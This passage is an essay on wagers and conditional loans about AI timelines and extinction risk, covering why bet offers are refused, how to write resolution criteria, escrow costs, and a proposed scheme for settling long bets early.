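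Colbourn said he valued his reputation more than the sums he was betting, and that he would not behave recklessly even if he thought doom was 90% likely. He blamed the danger from AI on people who ruin what everyone shares for a quick gain. Grilo found it reassuring that Colbourn wanted the money for a cause and not for himself. He also expected the world to look about as risky in 2027 as it did in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would be no more tempted to spend the repayment on preventing a disaster.

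### Should people who expect extinction borrow heavily?

When Caplan announced his bet with Colbourn, he wrote that he had never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He argued that they obviously would be if they took their own view seriously.

The economics partly supports him. Suppose someone expects to live another 44 years if the world survives, and can afford to spend $50,000 a year. They think there is a 50% chance that the world will end after four years, and the value they get from spending rises with its logarithm. If they could borrow without interest, they should spend about $92,000 a year for the first four years and about $46,000 a year after that. This would move about $167,000 of spending into the first four years and, if the world survived, reduce their later yearly spending by only about 8%.

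In practice, nobody lends on those terms. A borrower without security can rarely postpone all repayment for years, and Colbourn found that owning property may not be enough to get a mortgage. According to iter.ca, mortgages that postpone repayment have also become harder to find because they contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Interest and monthly payments both reduce how much it makes sense to borrow.

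Caplan's argument also assumes that people who expect doom want to enjoy themselves. Colbourn's main goal was to make doom less likely, so he needed to stay solvent and trustworthy for as long as possible. Large debts would also leave him less money to spend on the danger in later years if the world survived. He did borrow €10,000 for PauseAI at an effective 21% a year, which fits part of Caplan's prediction, but he spent it on a campaign rather than on his own enjoyment.

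How much people borrow or save also reveals little about what they expect. Fox discusses a 20-year-old who doesn't save for retirement because he or she expects the economy as we know it to end in 2040. He writes that most people who don't save are just careless, and those who expect a utopia have as little reason to save as those who expect extinction. People who do save may just be prudent, or they may expect the world to change completely and want to be rich when it does.

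## Why offered bets are refused, and what contract terms can change

The public record of AI bets contains only accepted offers, but most offers are not accepted. People who decline may differ from those who accept in more than their opinions about AI.

*AI Magazine*, published by the main professional society for AI researchers, once ran a column to collect bets between them. *Betting on bets* (2021), by the column's organizers, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, reports that after three years everyone liked the idea but almost nobody would bet. The organizers had published three full bets, all of which took what they called "arm twisting" in person. One of the organizers took a side in the first. The third began when they took over a conference workshop for an hour and had groups argue both sides of a question, and one group then took nearly a year to finish. They had also published ten predictions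 by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz as open challenges, but nobody accepted them.

Welty and colleagues suggested several obstacles to betting. A bettor faces roughly a 50% chance of public "shaming", which is unusual in science. Each bet took months to write, while researchers' careers depend on papers, citations and benchmark rankings. Scientists also have little practice at identifying exactly where they disagree. Writing the terms often changed the disagreement and sometimes the bettors' positions, so a published bet may show only the disagreement that remained after months of argument.

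### What people say when they decline

Grilo has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against AI transforming the world soon. In one version, described in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025), he bet at even odds that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028. He also wrote to prominent people who worry about AI, without success.

One commenter thought a $10,000 bet might be too small to be worth the effort. He suggested that Grilo give him $50,000 immediately and get $75,000 back if AI could not do a typical senior software engineer's job by 2031. Grilo replied that $50,000 was a large share of his savings. He also expected shares to grow by perhaps 10% a year, which would turn $50,000 into about $84,000 over five and a half years, so he expected to make more by investing the money even if he were sure to win the bet. He agreed that AI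 would largely automate software engineering by then, and doubted only that this would cause explosive economic growth.

When Grilo repeated his offer under *The case for AGI by 2030*, the article's author answered that his investments already exposed him heavily to short timelines. Someone in that position can profit from being right about AI without negotiating terms with a stranger. In an exchange in *All of Vasco Grilo's Comments + Replies*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit wasn't sure which side Grilo expected him to take. Kulveit had already bet at 8:1 that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, would prove less accurate than an earlier forecast by its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

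Kokotajlo and Grilo disagreed enormously about energy use in the 2030s but failed to find a bet. Kokotajlo's median date for humanity using a thousand times as much energy as today was 2031. Grilo assumed steady growth until then, which implied about 32 times as much energy by 2027, and offered to bet €10,000 against it. Kokotajlo replied that he expected energy use to explode only after general AI, and that his median for 2027 was the same as Grilo's, so they did not disagree about the statistics that would settle the bet.

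They then discussed superintelligence. Kokotajlo said money would be worth much less to him after general AI arrived, and that a cheap loan would suit him better than a prepaid bet. Grilo worked through the numbers and agreed. Kokotajlo had already made about $1,000 of prepaid bets to prove he was serious. He called making those bets irrational, and he didn't want to pay to prove his seriousness again.

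In an Econlib post, Scott Sumner gave different reasons for refusing small and large bets on the 2024 election. Small bets weren't worth the hassle. A bet of $10,000 or $100,000 would have involved his wife's money as well as his own, and she would not have enjoyed watching him lose thousands of dollars on politics. He had also become more averse to risk with age, and even a big win would no longer have changed his life.

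Sumner appeared to have an edge. He had given Trump a 50% chance of winning the popular vote, and he recalled markets giving 25% to 30%. By his own estimate, a $10,000 bet at a price of 30 cents had an expected profit of about $6,700. Trump won the popular vote, so the bet would have more than tripled Sumner's money.

### How refusals shape the record

Grilo suspected that people declined his offer because they did not really believe in short timelines. A refusal is weaker evidence of this if people who sincerely believe in short timelines also often refuse. Suppose half the people he approaches are sincere, and insincere people never accept. If sincere people accept half the time, one refusal lowers the chance that a person is sincere from 50% to 33%. If they accept only 5% of the time, one refusal lowers it to 49%. The answers Grilo received suggest that sincere people often refuse.

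Skeptics' refusals are also weak evidence of what they believe. For nearly a year before his bet with Grilo, Colbourn had an open offer on the social network X to borrow up to $250,000 and repay double in five years. That is a return of about 15% a year for anyone confident that the world would survive and Colbourn would pay. He got one taker, for about $30. Others who saw the offer may have expected the world to survive and still declined, because most people don't lend money to strangers on the internet.

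Open offers also attract people with unusual opinions. Suppose 1,000 people read a skeptic's even-money offer on an AI milestone, and only 20 of them give the milestone more than a 50% chance. Anyone who accepts to make money will be one of those 20. Readers learn that at least one person holds that view, but almost nothing about the other 980. A record of such bets makes the two sides look further apart than most of their members are.

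Selection also affects which questions people bet on. Bettors prefer events they can measure within a few years, so the record contains many bets on benchmark scores and economic statistics. Kokotajlo's case suggests that some of the largest disagreements are about what happens after the latest dates people are willing to bet on.

Failed negotiations over a bet can still reveal what someone believes. A blogger had given 60% odds to the kind of growth described in *AI 2027*, but he was willing to bet only that US output would grow by 10% in at least one of the next 15 years. A critic thought this absurdly cautious and questioned whether he believed what he had written. The blogger then said he put the chance of such growth by 2029 below 50%. They never made a bet, but readers learned more about his timing from the exchange than from his original post.

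### Are public bets a status move?

Another commenter on the EA Forum rejected the idea that willingness to bet can replace a record of accurate predictions. The commenter argued that in communities that admire betting, making a bet is a status move, and the attention it attracts completely obscures whatever the bet might have shown. The commenter thought a private bet kept secret until someone won it might be better evidence, but that trustworthy information that a person had made a lot of money from repeated AI bets in an anonymous market would really inspire confidence.

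Colbourn and Kokotajlo both bet partly to show that they were serious, so the objection that people bet for attention has some force. But attention can completely hide a bettor's belief only if it is worth as much to them as the stake, which is $10,000 in Grilo's offer. If bets of this size reliably brought attention worth that much, Grilo would have found opponents easily. The researchers whom Welty and colleagues approached may have refused partly because of the publicity.

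Keeping a bet secret until someone wins removes the early publicity but lets the bettor choose which bets to reveal. Someone who tosses a coin for ten private bets and mentions only the wins will, on average, report five wins and no losses. To prevent this, a third party would have to record every bet at the start.

Anonymous profits have a similar weakness, because traders who got lucky can reveal their names while the rest stay anonymous. The evidence is much better if a trader identifies the account to someone trustworthy before the results are known. Even then, a trader might profit by knowing when companies plan to release models, and that knowledge is not much help in predicting AI's effects in 2035.

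The commenter wanted to know whose forecasts to trust, and a record of repeated profits is more useful for that than one conspicuous bet. But a large public bet can help show whether a particular person believes their own forecast, long before anyone has built up a record. An anonymous account can't show this.

### Agreeing on who has won

Even people who want to bet need *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide who has won, and ordinary claims are often too vague to provide them. Sumner recalled Elon Musk tweeting that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, would escape arrest because he had donated to Democrats. A reader found that Musk had written "SBF was a major Dem donor, so no investigation". The reader thought Musk was talking about the past, but Sumner still thought he was implying that there would be no investigation. They could not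 have bet on the tweet without first agreeing on what it meant.

Other claims may never produce an outcome to check. Kulveit thought an endorsement from Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company. Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that Anthropic wouldn't pay $3 billion for one, assuming the endorsement was honest. But Yudkowsky and Soares weren't selling endorsements. Grilo rejected a version that would be settled only if a company sought technical help from Yudkowsky's institute, because he thought that was very unlikely to happen. Kulveit suggested asking someone close to another company to guess what it would do, but then the bet would have been on that person's opinion.

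Grilo's bet on superintelligence used a definition from Metaculus. The AI must be able to do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans, or learn to do so within seven days. It may design other systems to help, such as a robot that can beat professional football players. Grilo would pay $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if the Metaculus question resolved with a date by the end of 2028. The other bettor would pay him the same amount if it had not resolved by then, and nobody would pay if it resolved ambiguously.

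In January 2026 a commenter, fergusq, objected that a clearly non-general system could meet all of Metaculus' conditions for general AI, which would favor the forecaster, or that the question might never resolve because its terms were unclear, which would favor the skeptic. Grilo replied that he was using the question on superintelligence, which has much stricter conditions. Fergusq accepted this but noted that the question measures the time from a weaker form of general AI to superintelligence, so it still depends on the weaker definition. Fergusq would not bet a large sum on it.

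Other problems mostly favor the skeptic. A commenter imagined a superintelligence that exists in 2027 but works so quietly that people recognize it only in 2030, after the forecaster has paid. Metaculus might also close, remove the question or change its wording. And if superintelligence arrives, the forecaster may never receive the money, or may have no use for it.

Grilo's answer to the last problem was to offer a later deadline. In his example, a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance by the new date and expects an 80% chance of being paid after winning. The expected profit is

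0.6 × 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.4 × 10,000 = $800

Suppose the forecaster also allows a 10% chance that recognition comes too late and, separately, a 5% chance that the question disappears and never resolves. The chance of winning falls from 60% to 51%, and the expected profit of $800 becomes an expected loss of about $770. Someone could therefore think superintelligence more likely than not by the deadline and still be right to refuse. Grilo was willing to cancel the bet if Metaculus changed the rules, unless both sides wanted to continue. That would protect the forecaster from a change in wording but not from late recognition.

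An arbiter can settle cases the written rules do not cover, but bettors then have to predict the arbiter's judgment as well as the event. Welty and colleagues tried to limit this by counting the papers at major AI conferences that supported each side. They also complained that AI researchers publish almost only positive results, and if that is true, the count might favor whoever had bet that AI would succeed. Kulveit proposed that the three smartest AIs available in 2035 read what he and Grilo had written in 2026 and decide who had been more confused, overconfident and miscalibrated. This would cover many claims that are hard to put into a contract, but both men would have to trust judges that don't exist yet.

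### Making sure the loser pays

The simplest bets rely on trust. *Long Term Bets* (2019) describes three arrangements its author had used. With a reliable friend and a modest sum, he confirmed the terms by email. When the sum was larger or he trusted the other person less, both people paid into an investment account, and the winner would take the balance. This is a form of *escrow*, in which the stakes are set aside until someone wins. When trust was very low, he used Long Bets, a website where the Long Now Foundation holds the stakes, reviews the terms and settles disputes.

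Escrow protects the winner but ties up the money for years. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, an assessment from 2017, calculates how confident a bettor must be to make this worthwhile. Suppose each side puts in the same amount, the held money grows at a rate r, and each could have earned a rate s elsewhere. After t years, a bettor with a chance p of winning does better by betting only if

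p × 2 × (1 + r)^t > (1 + s)^t

With s at 7%, the required chance of winning is:

| Length of bet | Held money earns nothing | Held money earns 3% | Held money earns 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 57% | 54% | 50% |
| 5 years | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 10 years | 98% | 73% | 50% |
| 15 years | Impossible | 89% | 50% |

In a ten-year bet at 3%, the forecaster must think the event at least 73% likely, and the skeptic must think it at most 27% likely. Two people who disagree by less than 46 percentage points therefore have no financial reason to bet. Investing the stakes in a share fund removes most of this cost, though the fund could lose money.

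Under the Long Bets rules described in 2017, bettors staked at least $200 each at even odds for at least two years, and the winner's chosen charity received the money. The charity rule kept the site legal in the United States, but it also made winning worth less to a bettor who liked the other side's charity. The foundation kept half of the investment growth, which *Long Term Bets* calculates is equivalent to a 41% fee on a 30-year bet. A trusted friend could instead invest the stakes and give the full amount to the winner's charity, which would cost less.

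Requiring even odds excludes many disagreements. People with credences of 40% and 60% can bet against each other, but people with credences of 5% and 40% can't, although they are further apart, because both would bet against the event. By early 2017, the site had recorded only 29 bets in 15 years. One was a $20,000 bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass as a person in conversation. Twenty of the 29 were still open, and apart from a $1 million bet on hedge funds, the open bets totaled about $42,000.

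The site also shows that people may publish a prediction without being willing to bet on it. It had about 207 open predictions, each costing $50 to register. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* describes offers to bet against four of them, including claims that by 2020 people would be able to "fax" physical objects and that self-replicating machines would be commonplace. Only one of the four predictors is reported to have shown interest and begun negotiating. More than three times as many of the site's expired predictions had turned out false as true. A study of only the completed bets would have missed most of this overconfidence.

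Escrow can't solve the payment problem in a bet on extinction, because the forecaster needs to spend the money before the deadline. In 2025 Colbourn tried a different arrangement, in which a donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, a branch of the campaign Colbourn supports. Colbourn promised to pay the donor, or a charity of the donor's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation. He owes each payment only if more than a billion people are alive when it falls due. The donor published a legal template so that others could make similar *conditional gifts*.

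The terms improve on a simple prepaid bet in two ways. Colbourn would owe nothing after a catastrophe that killed most people but left some survivors, so the parties would not need to argue about whether the world had ended. The first payment also gives the donor an early test of whether Colbourn will pay. Ignoring interest, Colbourn breaks even if he thinks such a catastrophe has a one in three chance of happening before each date. Courts in some places refuse to enforce gambling contracts, so describing the payments as gifts might help. But the donor stressed that the template was not guaranteed to be enforceable, and a court might still treat the arrangement as a bet.

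Before betting with Colbourn, Grilo considered using a house Colbourn owned in Manchester as security. A commenter, Jason, warned that the law might treat the bet as an ordinary loan backed by a mortgage. The contract could then break lending rules because of its high implied interest rate or because the two men had not followed the required formalities. Other lenders might have a prior claim on the house, and forcing the sale of someone's main home is difficult in many places. Jason advised getting a local lawyer. In the end, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* simply gives both men's full names as "informal signatures".

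### Settling before the answer is known

Besiroglu suggested a way to bet on distant events without waiting decades for the money. The procedure in Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, works like this:

1. Two people bet on a distant event at agreed odds.
2. After five years, say, each sends a new probability to a trusted intermediary, who announces both at once.
3. They can then end the bet. The payment depends on how far the average of the two new probabilities is from the original odds.
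4. To discourage lying, each must accept further bets from the other, on either side, at odds based on the reported probabilities.

If the two bettors don't settle, they repeat the process every five years until they do or the event is decided. Besiroglu thought the prospect of further bets would encourage both to form accurate beliefs and agree.

Michael St Jules, a commenter, pointed out that money can change hands even if neither person changes their mind. Suppose a forecaster with a credence of 90% and a skeptic with a credence of 45% each stake $1,000 at a price of 50%. Five years later, both honestly report that their credences haven't changed. The average is 67.5%, 17.5 percentage points above the price. If they settle in proportion to that gap, the skeptic pays the forecaster 17.5% of the $2,000 in stakes, or $350. The skeptic pays only because the original price was much closer to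 the skeptic's credence than to the forecaster's, but an observer might conclude that new evidence had favored the forecaster.

Besiroglu replied that this is true of betting in general, since whoever gets the better odds can expect to make more money. St Jules accepted that but said observers could still learn little from the payment about which way beliefs were moving. Besiroglu thought the payment was informative unless one side had clearly made a mistake by accepting lopsided odds, and suggested giving the most weight to large bets and to bettors with good judgment. St Jules asked how anyone could tell that a bet was lopsided when both sides keep their credences private.

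Besiroglu's reply shows that the $350 isn't unfair to the skeptic, who agreed to the price, but it doesn't rescue the payment as evidence. The gap between the new average and the original price has two parts:

new average − price = (new average − old average) + (old average − price)

Only the first part of the payment reflects a change of mind, and an observer who sees just the total can't separate the two parts. If both people had also given the intermediary their honest credences at the start, the observer could subtract the second part, which here is the entire payment.

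The further bets may not keep the reports honest either. If the forecaster believes 90% but reports 100%, the average rises by five points and the settlement by $100, but the forecaster must then accept a further bet at a price of 100%. If that bet pays $500, the worse price costs only $50, so exaggerating is profitable. If it pays $2,000, the worse price costs $200, so exaggerating loses money, but understating becomes profitable. Reporting 80% loses $100 on the settlement and saves $200 on the further bet, because the skeptic will still bet against the event at 80%. The requirement to accept either side works best when people don't know which side their opponent will choose, but after five years of disagreement the forecaster and the skeptic do know.

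Another commenter, Dagon, doubted that two people who each thought the other irrational would move closer to the truth on a question nobody could test. Dagon recommended looking for short-term events on which their worldviews led to different predictions. St Jules suggested betting on how the Metaculus forecast or the price in a busy market would change over a few years. Such a bet settles quickly, but someone who expects the crowd to be slow to recognize the truth could be right about AI and still lose.

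Over dinner, Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil, agreed on a short-term test. Kokotajlo designs machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code, so he needs engineers. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to replace them within four years, while Erdil thought they probably wouldn't within 15. They staked no money, but agreed that Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's view if this happened within four years, and that Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's if it didn't.
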